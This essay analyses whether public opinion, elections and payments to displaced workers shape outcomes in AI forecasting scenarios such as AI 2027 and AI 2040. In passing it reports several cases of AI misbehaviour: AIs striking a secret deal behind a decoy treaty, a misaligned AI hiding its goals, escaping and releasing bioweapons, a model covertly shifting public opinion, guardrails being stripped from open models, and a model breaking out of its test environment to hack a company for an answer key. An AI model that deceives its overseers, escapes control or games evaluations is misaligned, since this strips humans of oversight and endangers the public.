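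The American and Chinese AIs have already negotiated a secret bargain and designed a public treaty as a decoy. The treaty gives both governments nearly everything they want, so they would probably have signed it even if their citizens had been indifferent.

AI 2027 ends without settling its largest decision, which is whether the Oversight Committee gives up control of the AIs. The committee still controls them after the 2028 election, and AI 2027 expects people to realise this eventually and demand that it hand power back to democratic institutions. The committee would then have to do so or subvert democracy. If its members disagree, some of them could alert Congress or the press, and control might spread to Congress and then to the public. If they stick together, Congress could do little against AIs that run the government, industry and the military. Public demand would force the committee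 to choose, but the choice would depend mainly on whether its members were united. AI 2027 considers both outcomes plausible.

The table applies the pivotal test to each decision.

| Decision | Ending | Who decides | What the public wants | Is public opinion pivotal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create the Oversight Committee, October 2027 | Both | White House | Angry about Agent-4, no single demand | Probably not, but it contributes |
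| Keep OpenBrain's chief executive, October 2027 | Both | White House | Not stated | No sign of it; employees' protests probably are |
| Keep using Agent-4, October 2027 | Race | Oversight Committee, 6–4 | Strong backlash against it | No |
| Slow down and reassess, October 2027 | Slowdown | Oversight Committee, 6–4 | Mostly hostile to AI, divided on the remedy | Possibly |
| Shut down Agent-4, autumn 2027 | Slowdown | OpenBrain's leaders | As above | Not directly |
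| Pay displaced workers, late 2027 | Slowdown | Congress | Help, among other demands | Probably |
| Refuse China's pause, November 2027 | Race | President, urged by OpenBrain | Mostly favours talks | No |
| Take over rivals' computing power, November 2027 | Slowdown | President, with the rivals' consent | Not stated | No sign of it |
| Race to beat China, February 2028 | Slowdown | President, after consulting the committee | Mostly wants AI to stop | No |
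| Sign the treaty, July 2028 | Slowdown | Both governments, on terms set by AIs | Favours a deal | Probably not, but it contributes |
| Give up control of the AIs, after 2028 | Slowdown | Oversight Committee | Expected to demand it | Left open |

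## What part does the public play in the other scenarios?

In AI 2027, the decisive vote comes in the same month that people first learn about Agent-4 from a leak, and more than a year before the next presidential election. The public might have more influence in a slower or more open scenario. We can roughly check this in the other scenarios by asking what people know, what they want, what they do about it, and whether the outcome would have been different without them.

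### How AI 2040 reaches its deal

AI 2040 is the AI Futures Project's own slower scenario. Thomas Larsen, who led the work, expected superintelligence around 2030, so it arrives then in the scenario unless governments step in. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that this timeline was rather long by his standards. Under it, Americans vote in a presidential election before the decisive choice.

People see a good deal of AI before that choice, according to the plot summary in *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026). In 2027 America has two workforces, one of people and one of AI agents, and Congress passes an AI Transparency Act that changes little. By 2028 the data centres under construction cost twice the American military budget, and AI is the biggest election issue. People can tell without a whistleblower that something enormous is happening, although outsiders still can't see the companies'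 research.

In 2029 the President declares that the race to superintelligence must end and proposes international cooperation. China accepts, partly because it is losing the race and an enforced tie suits it. Its leaders have also been worrying about job losses, rogue superintelligence, and what America might do to them if it built superintelligence first. Chinese citizens have no vote on the deal, but their leaders' fear of social unrest is another reason for it.

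The two governments don't trust each other, so they start with things they can check. The owners of large data centres and their suppliers declare what they have bought and sold, and each country sends inspectors to the other. By the end of the year, each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its AI computing power. Companies stop training new models in the meantime but keep running existing ones for customers. Most other countries then join. Training restarts in 2030 under shared limits, and stops again in 2035, when AI matches the top human experts in every field. The members use the second pause to work on alignment, and resume developing AI towards superintelligence in 2040.

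Public alarm plays a small part in Alexander's Astral Codex Ten account of the deal. The government becomes alarmed when a series of "Mythos moments", named after an Anthropic model whose hacking ability worried officials in 2026, convinces it that events are getting out of control. Analysts keep warning that China will pull ahead if America slows down alone, so a wise president proposes that both countries slow down together.

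Alexander says that America is wise "by narrative fiat", meaning that it makes only good choices, while other countries behave realistically. This assumption also covers American voters. AI 2040 can show what might follow from a deal, but it is not evidence that public pressure would produce one.

Alexander does invoke the public when pitching Plan A to people who dislike it. He argues that the technology industry should accept the plan because an angry public might later demand something worse. He cites Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready gets to shape it. He tells people who think the public will never challenge AI "good luck with that". This argument gives public opinion some influence before anyone has voted or marched, but only if the industry believes the threat.

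### Would the deal happen without public alarm?

In AI 2040, public alarm probably helps to put AI at the top of the agenda. If American voters did not care about AI, the alarming incidents would still have happened, and officials would still fear losing control. A president might propose the same deal, but would have less reason to make it the first business of a new term.

It does much less to explain why the President picks a deal with China. The scenario has five options:

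- Plan A is the deal.
- Plan B is to sabotage China's AI projects and use the extra time for safety work.
- Plan C is to spend a few months of America's lead on safety.
- Plan D is to race at full speed.
- Plan S is to shut down frontier AI development.

Voters frightened of AI could support a deal or a shutdown, and those frightened of China could support sabotage. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement suggested a sixth option. With AI as the most prominent issue, the reader argued, candidates would compete to offer the simplest answer, a government takeover of the AI companies. The reader pointed out that the Defense Production Act might supply the legal authority, and that the United States had once banned alcohol.

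An angry electorate makes it likely that a government will act, but not clear what it will do. Hamamoto reports that Lifland estimates the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI at 72% under Plan A, 50% under the more violent form of Plan B and 25% under Plan D. Lifland has little confidence in the exact figures but is confident that Plan A is much better than B, C or D. If so, the public would gain much less by pushing its government into sabotage than by pushing it into a deal.

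Almost nothing important happens in AI 2040 before the deal with China, which Kokotajlo later told Lawfare was a possible regret. Kokotajlo said there is "a lot of demand domestically for regulations" whatever China does, and a country that already regulates its own companies may find it easier to get a deal. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo now thinks America should regulate first and then invite China to match it. Since Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, slowing American progress would also slow China's.

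This revision would give the public a bigger part, because Americans can press their representatives for a domestic law but have no such influence over the Chinese government. A domestic law would also weaken the argument that prevails over public opinion in AI 2027, which is that nothing can be done until China agrees.

So far, accidents and insiders have raised Kokotajlo's hopes more than voters have. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, while looking for an answer key. Kokotajlo then put the odds of Plan A at 18%, up from 15%, and those of Plan D at 20%, down from 30%. Kokotajlo was also encouraged by a petition in which about 1,000 employees of AI companies said the government should be able to slow AI development. As in AI 2027, these employees are insiders, and their employers had to respond. OpenAI and Anthropic more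 or less endorsed the petition.

### What people can find out after the deal

In AI 2027, only about 250 people know everything Agent-2 can do. In AI 2040, by contrast, companies have to do their AI research in the open from 2030, so anyone can learn how they train each model. AI 2040 calls this total research transparency.

The plan separates data centres that only run finished models for customers from those that do research and training. People's conversations in the first kind stay as private as they are now. In the second kind, inspectors from several countries work on site, and the companies publish almost everything they do there, including their code and training methods. They keep the model weights secret, because anyone who got these numbers, which make up a trained model, could run a copy.

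Members of the public can ask the research centres for information, or buy computing time there and run their own experiments. The plan limits outgoing data to about one megabyte a second to stop anyone smuggling out the weights. People bid for a share of this connection, and any data they take out also goes into a free public database. A rich company can choose what to look at first, but it can't keep the results to itself.

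Most people will never read a training log, but they benefit when many more experts can read one. Kokotajlo argued in the Lawfare interview that a government regulator is just a few people, who may lack expertise or fall under a company's influence. If the records are public, universities, rival companies and campaigners can check the regulator's work. Public records also help courts and legislatures. The Supreme Court could hardly judge whether a president was using AI unconstitutionally if it did not know how the AI had been trained or what it was doing.

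Kokotajlo's example is a chatbot with 100 million American users and a hidden bias towards one candidate. Each user sees only their own conversations, in which a slight bias is hard to notice, but the combined effect across users could swing an election. Kevin Frazier, the interviewer, mentioned research by Jillian Fisher of the University of Washington, which found that even brief contact with a subtly biased chatbot can shift people's views. If training records were public, an outsider might find the bias before the election, and voters could take it into account.

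Transparency can't explain the deal, though, because companies don't start publishing their research until 2030, a year after the President's proposal and two years after the election. Voters in 2028 decide with roughly the information voters have today, plus whatever they have learned from using AI at work.

AI 2040 also tries to narrow the gap between the AI that companies have and what everyone else has. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that it would be far better for the world if AI companies automated other people's jobs first and their own last. The companies are doing the reverse, so the fastest changes happen where the public can't see them. Under Plan A, dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders, and people can encounter the strongest AI in use in their ordinary lives.

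### Keeping the deal alive until 2040

The deal has to last eleven years, which include the presidential elections of 2032 and 2036. American voters could elect someone who wants to leave it, which arguably gives them more power over its survival than they had over its creation. Alexander treats collapse as the main danger of going too slowly, and notes that arms-control treaties tend not to last.

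Public consent matters in Plan A, although no single decision in the plot depends on it. People's lives keep getting better under the plan. AI improves until 2035, the economy continues to grow fast during the pause that follows, and people who lose their jobs receive a generous dividend. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger thezvi gives this as one reason the authors prefer Plan A to a complete shutdown, because an agreement that stopped progress and offered people nothing in return would be less stable.

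AI also helps create the political will. Alexander concedes that readers may doubt whether a government that can solve its problems will do so. The authors answer that voters, politicians and journalists will consult trustworthy AI forecasters, which can convince them that good policies will work and that the alternative may be mass poverty or worse.

The public's role is a weak point in these scenarios. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, a superhuman AI secretly improves the public's opinion of AI. AI 2040 has safeguards against this, since people can compare many competing AIs and see how each was trained. But if most voters back the plan because AI forecasters advise it, their support depends on how good the forecasters are, and the public would be decisive only in that a person or an AI had to persuade it.

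Voters would also have to judge policies for a world that had changed enormously since the last election. Kokotajlo expects the political factions of 2037 to be fighting over quite different issues from today's, partly because of ideas that AIs will have discovered. Humans will still think at their usual speed while their AI assistants think a hundred times faster, so Kokotajlo expects society to change at a pace somewhere in between. That is still slow compared with the intelligence explosion in AI 2027.

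People outside America and China have less of a say. Alexander describes the other countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", who follow the rules in exchange for shared benefits. The plan also needs some of them to host the two powers' new data centres. China builds its centres in Canada, where American forces could easily seize them, and America builds its own in Mongolia, within easy reach of Chinese forces. This is meant to discourage both from breaking the deal, because if it collapsed, each would destroy its own computers to keep them out of enemy hands.

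Kyle Corbitt, one of the critics thezvi quotes, can't see Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres, however good the economics, when Canada was chosen because it is a soft target. thezvi doesn't think this is an especially hard part of the problem as long as the money is good enough. Corbitt's objection seems stronger than thezvi allows. Local people have stopped ordinary building projects, and they would have better reasons to fight a data centre that two nuclear powers had agreed to treat as a hostage. The plan does include other options, such as remote kill switches.

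The public loses its power to change course in 2040. By then, regulators are gradually loosening the rules, and people hand over so many institutions and so much equipment that they could no longer shut the AIs down. In Alexander's version, elected leaders still run day-to-day policy, but AIs have the final say over decisions such as launching nuclear weapons. This arrangement protects people from a coup if the alignment work has succeeded, but voters cannot undo it if that work has failed.

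### Stories of secret projects

Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness also predicts alarm in Washington, but in its scenario the alarm leads to more secrecy. He estimated in 2024 that perhaps a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI companies, understood what was coming. Officials become frightened around 2026 or 2027. The leading companies then agree to merge into a national project, a few hundred researchers move to a secure site, and Congress provides trillions of dollars for chips and power.

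Congress would have to approve that money, which could give voters some leverage. OpenBrain, the company in AI 2027, never needs Congress to approve its funding. But Aschenbrenner expects Congress to fund the project out of fear of China, and he describes no public campaign against it. In his scenario, citizens pay for the project through taxes but can no longer follow the work, and any alarm they feel adds to the pressure to build faster.

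In Clymer's How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years, the public has almost nothing to respond to. A company's AI becomes misaligned during internal development, hides it, and escapes the company's control. It then helps bring about a war between the United States and China, and later releases biological weapons. By the time ordinary people could know what they are facing, it is too late for them to act. Stronger public opposition to AI in general might have prevented the company from building such a system, but the story gives people no particular reason to object in time.

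### Stories of visible harm

In the second ending of the Centre for Future Generations' Plateau scenario, everyone can see the danger, but it is still too late. AI progress seems to have stalled until FrontierAI, a fictional company, makes a breakthrough in 2027. Four months later, its rival OmniAI releases a comparable model whose weights anyone can download. OmniAI adds guardrails against misuse, and campaigners call for regulation. Governments, especially in Europe, are not convinced, because open models are useful to their public services.

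In December, a group of researchers breaks through the models' guardrails. Criminals use the uncensored versions to attack shops, delivery networks and local governments. People are furious with the whole AI industry, and protests break out in major capitals. The protests can't get the models withdrawn, because nobody can recall a model once copies are on the internet.

In the following months, the United States, the European Union and China pass laws against publishing the weights of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Public anger probably speeds this up, but the attacks are doing billions of dollars of damage, which gives governments a strong reason to act even if nobody protests. The campaigners had a better chance of making a difference before the guardrails failed, when a ban could still have prevented the harm, but they had too little support then.

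In the other ending of the same scenario, FrontierAI's big training run disappoints, AI shares crash, and the technology ends up as a useful tool. Most people have time to adapt, and by 2029 AI is widely available. The public seems contented and has little to demand, but this is because of the technical limits on AI rather than anything the public does.

Restrictions that address people's immediate fears can still leave them with less control over AI. In the Centre's Big AI scenario, public scepticism fades as AI becomes part of everyday life. Then a series of crises over deepfakes (realistic fake videos or recordings) pushes the United States towards restricting open models in 2027. This helps a few large companies take over the market, and in one ending even governments can't challenge them. In AI 2027, the slowdown that the public may have helped bring about also leaves OpenBrain much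 larger.

Economic harm gives people a different kind of influence in The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis, which the investment research firm Citrini Research published in February 2026. It is a thought experiment, not a forecast, written as a memo from June 2028. Companies replace office workers with AI, and the workers spend less. Other companies lose sales, so they cut costs by buying more AI and laying off more people. By then, unemployment is 10.2% and American shares have fallen 38% from their peak.

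People's spending matters a great deal in Citrini's story, but they don't withhold it to put pressure on companies. Workers spend less because they have lost their jobs, so they can't choose to start spending again, as boycotters can when a company gives in. There is also an organised protest, in which demonstrators block the entrances to the San Francisco offices of OpenAI and Anthropic for three weeks. The crisis leads politicians to debate payments to displaced workers and a tax on AI computing, but they are still arguing when the memo ends. Companies keep using more AI throughout, because each of them still saves money by doing so.

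Protest has a clearer effect on AI itself in An Optimistic 2027 Timeline, a reply to AI 2027 by the writer Yitzi. It helps slow AI development, and superhuman AI doesn't arrive by the end of the decade. Other forces also contribute to the slowdown, so even this scenario doesn't show that protest alone would be enough.

### Time, secrecy and the power to stop

The table compares the main decisions by how long people have to respond, what they can see, and whether anyone can still change course.

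| Story and decision | Time to respond | What people can see | Can anyone still stop it? | Is public opinion pivotal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027: keep using Agent-4 | Less than a month | A leaked memo | Yes | Not in the race ending; possibly in the slowdown ending |
| AI 2040: propose a deal with China | About two years | AI at work, data centres, alarming incidents | Yes | Possibly to acting at all; probably not to choosing a deal |
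| Situational Awareness: start a national project | A year or two | AI products, but little of the project | Yes, if Congress refuses the money | No sign of it |
| How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years: the AI's takeover | Almost none | Almost nothing in time | No | No |
| Centre for Future Generations: release OmniAI's model | Weeks before the guardrails fail | The model, then the attacks | Not after the release | No |
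| Citrini: replace office workers | About two years | Job losses and falling incomes | Yes | Not to the use of AI; possibly to payments |

Public opinion has its best chance of changing the outcome when people have a year or more, can see what is happening, and still have something to stop. They also need a decision that voters can influence. Citrini's workers have about as long as the voters in AI 2040, but they face thousands of separate companies, each with its own reason to cut jobs, while the President in AI 2040 can settle the matter with one policy. AI 2027's slowdown is the main exception to the need for a year or more, and it requires both a whistleblower and a committee that is already split 6–4.

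When a company keeps its model secret, as OpenBrain does, the public can't see the danger, but the company or the government can still switch the model off. Publishing the weights, as OmniAI does, lets everyone examine the model but makes it impossible to withdraw, so a ban could only affect the next model.

AI 2040 tries to avoid this problem by publishing the research and keeping the model weights secure. It also steers companies towards progress that comes from larger data centres, which governments can shut down, rather than from better algorithms, which they can't withdraw once people know them. If this worked, people would know enough to object, and their governments would still be able to respond. But in the scenario, the public gets this arrangement only after the President has made the deal.

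## What do elections and parties do in the scenarios?

A presidential election lets Americans replace the person who makes the biggest decisions about AI. AI 2040's deal with China comes soon after a presidential election. AI 2027's slowdown ending includes a campaign that runs from the March 2028 primaries, when the parties choose their candidates, to the vote in November.

### The campaign in AI 2027

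AI is the first thing on voters' minds when the Vice President heads into Super Tuesday, the day in March when many states hold their primaries. Most people want it to stop. OpenBrain's net approval has risen to about −20%, from −35% the previous July, even though AI is now more prominent in voters' minds.

The Vice President campaigns on having prevented OpenBrain from creating dangerous superintelligence, although the administration has pushed AI forward. The Vice President's claim is partly true, because the Oversight Committee's vote to slow down led to Agent-4's shutdown. But the President decided only a month earlier to race China, and in April OpenBrain builds Safer-4, a superintelligence, while some people beg for more time to check that it is safe. Voters in the March primaries can't weigh any of this, because the President doesn't announce superhuman AI until May.

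The other candidates make nearly the same promises. They all support "AI for good" schemes and a safety net for people who lose their jobs, and they promise to be tough on OpenBrain's leaders and to pursue some mixture of beating China and staying safe. By the conventions, both parties also promise a basic income to anyone who loses a job.

Most voters want to stop AI, but no candidate seems to offer that. This is one of the less believable parts of the story. A minor candidate in a crowded primary has little to lose and could stand out by promising to stop AI. Fear of China might explain why nobody does, since such a candidate would have to say what happens if China continues developing it.

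In March the Vice President is far behind. Voters are angry that the government seems to be hiding things, anxious about their jobs and frightened by the military build-up against China. Over the summer the administration releases more information, the build-up slows, and the July treaty makes war much less likely. The Vice President has a five-point lead by September and wins easily in November.

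The administration has an obvious reason to want a popular treaty, since its candidate is losing, but AI 2027 doesn't list the election among the treaty's causes.

### Who gets the best campaign adviser

Safer-3, OpenBrain's best model in March, could be the greatest campaign adviser in the world. With a government's resources, it could easily outdo organisations such as the CIA at influencing large numbers of people, and its campaigns would be cheaper, faster and harder to trace. If only one candidate had its help, that candidate would probably win.

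The Oversight Committee has to decide who gets this help. Its members support different candidates, and they have already agreed to monitor each other's use of the AI, so none of them can secretly ask it for campaign advice. Some members argue that the sitting government should be able to ask the AI which policies people want, because the answers would help the public as well as the government's chances of re-election. Others reply that the same argument applies to the government's opponents. The committee agrees to give both major parties equal access. Some members act on principle, but they also know a colleague could go to the press, and they expect Congress, the courts and the public to react badly if the committee picks the next president.

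The decision is fair to the two main candidates, but the committee has gained a power that no unelected body had before. Candidates normally get help from many consultants, donors and volunteers, and if one refuses, they can look for another. In AI 2027, one adviser is far better than all the rest, and ten to twenty people control it. They could decide the election but choose not to. Voters have to rely on that restraint, because AI 2027 mentions no law that requires equal access and no court that enforces it. The committee could change its mind before the next election.

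The committee also has a stake in the election whose rules it is setting. The Vice President's opponent wants to transfer control of the AIs from the committee to Congress. The committee includes the President and several of the President's allies, but few of the opponent's supporters.

Equal access has gaps, too. It covers the two major parties, so an independent would have no access. The candidates also can't make equal use of the same advice. If Safer-4 advises the President on handling a crisis, the opponent gets that advice too and can try to stop the President from taking the credit. But only the President can act on it, for example by signing a treaty.

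In May, the same month the Vice President accepts the nomination, OpenBrain releases a version of Safer-4 with secret instructions to improve public sentiment about AI. This creates a bigger imbalance, because the model can help the Vice President, whose administration is responsible for AI, without mentioning the election. The committee's rule on campaign advice doesn't appear to cover this.

### What the result changes

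In AI 2027, the Vice President wins the election and announces the beginning of a new era, but the scenario doesn't describe any decision the new President makes. Robots, cures and basic income arrive in 2029, probably much as they would have under the opponent, whose party had also promised a basic income.

The new President can't easily undo the treaty either. The United States and China are replacing their chips with new ones that run only Consensus-1, an AI whose first priority is to enforce the treaty, whatever later orders it receives. By October 2028 these chips are a significant minority of the total, and once they are a large majority, neither country can break the treaty without fighting its own machines. So around the time of the election, the next president loses most of the freedom to try to withdraw that an ordinary treaty would leave.

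The candidates' one important disagreement is about who controls the AIs. At town-hall meetings, the Vice President describes the Oversight Committee as a group of national security experts and technocrats who understand Safer-4. The opponent demands more information and says that Congress should be in charge. The Vice President replies that Congress would be much too slow, and this mostly satisfies the public.

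A win for the opponent might have changed this. The committee would have faced a hostile President with a mandate to take the AIs away from it, and its members would have found it harder to stay united and quiet. They might still have refused to give up the AIs, since they controlled a superintelligence and the opponent didn't. The election probably didn't affect whether superintelligence exists, because the committee and OpenBrain had settled that by April, but it could have affected who controls it.

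### Campaigns in the other scenarios

AI 2040's election comes at an earlier stage of AI development. In 2028, AI agents still can't do all of a programmer's work without people managing them, and most white-collar jobs involve managing agents, according to SmarterX's *The 90-Page Plan to Delay Superintelligent AI Until 2040*. The President and a few technology executives are accumulating power. Reporters and voters keep asking both presidential candidates what they will do about AI, and the candidates "try out increasingly dramatic ideas on the campaign trail".

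The campaign in *AI 2040 Plan A* is closer to real electoral competition than the one in *AI 2027*, where everyone promises much the same. Candidates choose from five broad plans, ranging from a full-speed race to a complete shutdown. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that large parts of the public would probably want the shutdown. The winner instead proposes a deal with China, but Kokotajlo explained on Lawfare's *Scaling Laws* podcast that this is only because the scenario assumes the government does what the scenario's authors recommend, so the election's outcome is less of a prediction than the campaign.

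In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander presents Plan A as a minimum standard that real voters can hold politicians to. When a politician proposes a retraining programme or a ban on data centres, voters can ask whether that politician has a vision of where AI leads, and whether it is as good as Plan A.

An election is the turning point in a scenario by New Consensus, an American think tank. An AI bubble bursts and sets off the worst economic crisis since the Great Depression, with mass layoffs and bank failures. Millions lose their jobs to AI during a summer of record heat, hurricanes and wildfires. Voters elect Kate Park, who by May 2029 has completed what the scenario calls the most remarkable first 100 days of any president. The voters are responding to damage they can see, and no company has a superintelligence that could make their choice irrelevant. But the story opens after Park has succeeded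 and is presented as something to imagine, so it is weak evidence that voters would choose such a president.

Citrini's memo about mass layoffs is dated June 2028, so it ends five months before the election in which unemployed voters could have punished politicians for failing to act.

### Could a candidate win by promising to nationalise AI?

The reader who suggested a government takeover in a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement was objecting more broadly that AI 2040 underrates politics. The scenario assumes that by 2028 political leaders will see AI the way AI safety researchers do, as a race to superintelligence that can't be separated from rivalry with China. The reader thinks most politicians regard AI and China as unrelated subjects. A candidate who sees them that way will have no reason to offer voters a deal with China, and could instead promise to take over companies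 that people already dislike.

The first half of this objection is strong because most voters in AI 2027 and AI 2040 worry about their jobs or about AI itself, and an agreement involving inspectors and declared data centres is hard to explain at a rally. Kokotajlo later preferred to regulate American companies first, which makes the plan easier to campaign on because a candidate can promise domestic rules without relying on China.

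It is less clear that nationalisation would win out over other proposals. A shutdown is just as simple and closer to what voters in AI 2027 want. The reader's example, the American ban on alcohol, supports a shutdown better than a takeover, since the government closed breweries rather than running them. Voters who want AI to stop may not be satisfied if the government continues the same research.

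The candidates in AI 2027 promise only to be tough on OpenBrain's leaders. They don't try to outdo each other with promises about the company, although its net approval is −20%. A promise to take it over would offer voters something that had largely happened already, because by then the government jointly manages OpenBrain through the Oversight Committee and the President has forced its rivals to sell it most of their computing power. The candidates in AI 2040 have more to promise because nobody has taken over the private companies.

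Winning an election on such a promise would not be enough to carry it out. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls laws and budgets, courts decide disputes over property, and states influence energy and construction. Friedman is criticising Plan A, but most of this applies even more strongly to nationalisation. A takeover would probably require Congress to pay for some of the most valuable companies in the world, whereas Plan A leaves them with their owners. The Defense Production Act might not authorise a takeover. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorised it.

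The reader also argues that a deal with China is incompatible with private ownership, because a government would make the deal only if it thought superintelligence was very dangerous, and in that case it would not leave it to companies. But governments often leave dangerous technology in private hands and regulate it. Under Plan A, each country regulates its own companies, and inspectors can check data centres whoever owns them. Ownership would matter more if the companies resisted.

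Nationalising the AI companies would also leave open how fast to develop AI. A president who controlled the companies could stop them, make a deal or race harder, as the national project does in Situational Awareness. AI 2040 should probably have included nationalisation among its options, because a candidate could plausibly win an election by promising it. But it would mainly change who makes the decision, and it would give one person the kind of power that Plan A tries to spread among many companies and countries.

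### Would a different winner choose differently?

AI 2027 never gives the parties settled positions on AI. In October 2027 the opposition party is more eager than the governing party to stop it, but by February 2028 populists across the spectrum want stricter controls, and in March the candidates sound alike. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Where the candidates stand on AI* that the real front-runners for 2028 had already taken clearly different positions by December 2026.

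If candidates do sound alike, voters can't use their promises to tell them apart. *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes*, an online post, makes this argument about the real election. Candidates in the general election will talk cautiously about AI by default, so voters who care about it have to find sincere candidates earlier and support them in the primaries. According to the post, AI probably won't be among voters' top two concerns by then. But voters' concerns are so scattered that AI could matter as much as immigration without a large share of voters prioritizing it. That would be enough to change what candidates say and whom they hire. Advisers hired for a campaign may later influence the president's views.

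The choice of president could matter a great deal in AI 2040. Lifland estimates the chance of avoiding an AI takeover at 72% under Plan A and 25% under Plan D, the full-speed race. If one candidate were certain to carry out Plan A and the other Plan D, the election would change that chance by 47 percentage points. If the first candidate had only a 50% chance of getting Plan A past Congress and the courts, and would otherwise end up with Plan D, electing them would still give about a 48% chance of avoiding a takeover, roughly 23 points more than electing their opponent. These figures are rough guesses, but even a much smaller difference would be a good reason to vote.

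An election winner's attitude to inspections may matter more than their general position on AI. In the short scenarios for Plans B, C and D, the United States also negotiates with China, but the talks fail because the American government won't let China verify American compliance. A candidate could campaign for talks, win, and still end up in a race by refusing to admit Chinese inspectors.

A president's party could affect whether they can make a deal on AI. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten says that only Nixon could have opened relations with China, and thinks an AI deal would likewise need a right-wing president with firm support on the right and some trust on the left. If so, the candidate who most wants a deal may not be the one most able to get it. A formal treaty would need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, so it would almost certainly need votes from both parties.

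The authors themselves consider Plan D the most likely path, with a probability of 25% to 50%, according to Timewell.

### Does the election come in time?

In AI 2027's race ending, December 2027 is probably the last month in which humans could keep control. Americans vote eleven months later, on 7 November 2028, and the winner takes office on 20 January 2029. Even an electorate united against AI could not replace the President in time. The table shows what happens if the same events come one or two years later.

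| Timing of the race ending | Leak about Agent-4 | Last month of human control | Compared with the vote | Compared with the inauguration | Who is President in that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | October 2027 | December 2027 | 11 months before | 13 months before | The winner of 2024 |
| One year later | October 2028 | December 2028 | 1 month after | 1 month before | The winner of 2024 |
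| Two years later | October 2029 | December 2029 | 13 months after | 11 months after | The winner of 2028 |

With a one-year delay, the leak and the Oversight Committee's vote would fall in the last weeks of the campaign. Public pressure would then be much harder to ignore, since the governing party could lose the White House within days. China's offer of a pause would arrive in November. Refusing it could lose the President's party the election, but there would be little immediate risk once polling day had passed. Even if voters chose a candidate who wanted the pause, the outgoing President would still make the decision.

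With a two-year delay, the new President would take office in time, but voters would know much less. By November 2028, events would have reached the point they reach in AI 2027 in November 2026, when junior programmers are struggling to find work and 10,000 people march in Washington. The leak would still be eleven months away. Voters would be choosing the President who later has to deal with Agent-4, but they would probably be deciding on other issues.

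Ideally, people would learn about Agent-4 before they vote, and the winner would take office before humans lose control. AI 2027's pace makes this almost impossible. At most 91 days pass between the leak in October and the end of December, and 74 days separate the vote from the inauguration. For both conditions to hold at that pace, the leak would have to come between 21 October and 7 November 2028, and the new President would have at most 17 days to act. A slower intelligence explosion would help more than a later one. If everything after the leak took twice as long, the window would grow from 17 days to about 15 weeks.

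Estimates published in 2026 put the events of AI 2027 on both sides of the November 2028 election and the January 2029 inauguration. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at 65% of the scenario's pace, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and the new President would take office partway through it. In August, the AI Futures Project estimated the real pace at 70% to 90% of the scenario's. The scenario covers the 33 months from its publication to the end of December 2027. At 90% of its pace, these events would take about 37 months and end in April 2028, well before the election. At 70%, they would take about 47 months and end around the start of March 2029, six weeks after the inauguration.

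By November, Lifland and colleagues had moved their forecasts earlier and expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Their main reason was an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Their simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Their full model gave February 2027 when they kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up progress.

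In AI 2027, OpenBrain has such a system in September 2027, three months before humans probably lose their last chance to keep control. Adding three months to the November estimates puts that last chance between May 2027 and early autumn 2028, before the vote. In August, less than three months before those estimates, Kokotajlo had put the median for the same system at the end of 2028, which puts the last chance around March 2029, under the next President.

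These dates are uncertain, and the gap could be much longer than three months. If the system arrived in mid-2028 and humans kept control for another eight months, the new President would take office before they lost it. The forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so they show how soon political action would have to come, not how likely it is.

If the November forecasts are right, the last national election before the decisive moment was the November 2026 midterm. It chose the House of Representatives and a third of the Senate for the Congress that sits until January 2029. Voters would then be relying on Congress, which AI 2027 considers too slow and divided to stop OpenBrain.

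## What are the payments for, and do they leave people any power?

Governments in AI 2027 and AI 2040 often ignore what the public wants done about AI, but they do send people money. Money can make people comfortable without giving them any say in what happens next, so Jacobs and Imas (2026), in *Economic Policy for AGI*, judge eleven economic policies on agency and democratic empowerment separately from welfare. Most of the scenarios' payments look good on welfare. Whether they leave people any power depends on why governments pay and what recipients could do if the money stopped.

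### From job training to a luxurious income

In AI 2027, the White House offers job training and unemployment insurance in August 2027 to "placate" the public, so this help is a response to public pressure. It is also cheap. Unemployment rises by about one percentage point, or roughly 1.7 million people, in the year to October. If each of them drew $450 a week for six months, the total would be about $20 billion, a fifth of what OpenBrain had spent on its computing cluster by late 2025.

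In the slowdown ending, Congress then sends displaced workers a few payments like those of the COVID-19 pandemic. The pandemic payments came in three rounds in 2020 and 2021 and totaled at most $3,200 per adult, less than three weeks' pay for a typical full-time worker today. Payments of that size would help someone between jobs, but not someone whose occupation had disappeared.

By 2028, public pressure is less evident. In the race ending, politicians who take advice from Agent-5 show "an uncharacteristic generosity" towards people who have lost their jobs. This costs them little, because tax revenue is growing as fast as the economy. The luxurious basic income follows by late 2029, when human leaders lead in name only. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't explain why the AIs allow it. Presumably it is a cheap way to keep people calm until Consensus-1 is sure of winning and attacks in mid-2030.

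In the slowdown ending, basic income starts as a promise both parties make to compete for votes in the 2028 campaign. In the race ending, by contrast, an AI supports people it has no further use for.

### AI 2040's Citizen's Dividend

AI 2040 has the largest payment, the Citizen's Dividend, which goes to every American adult whether or not they have lost a job. According to Astral Codex Ten, "the electorate" introduces it once AIs can do most white-collar work. This is the clearest case in the scenarios of voters giving themselves an income, although the story assumes America makes only good choices.

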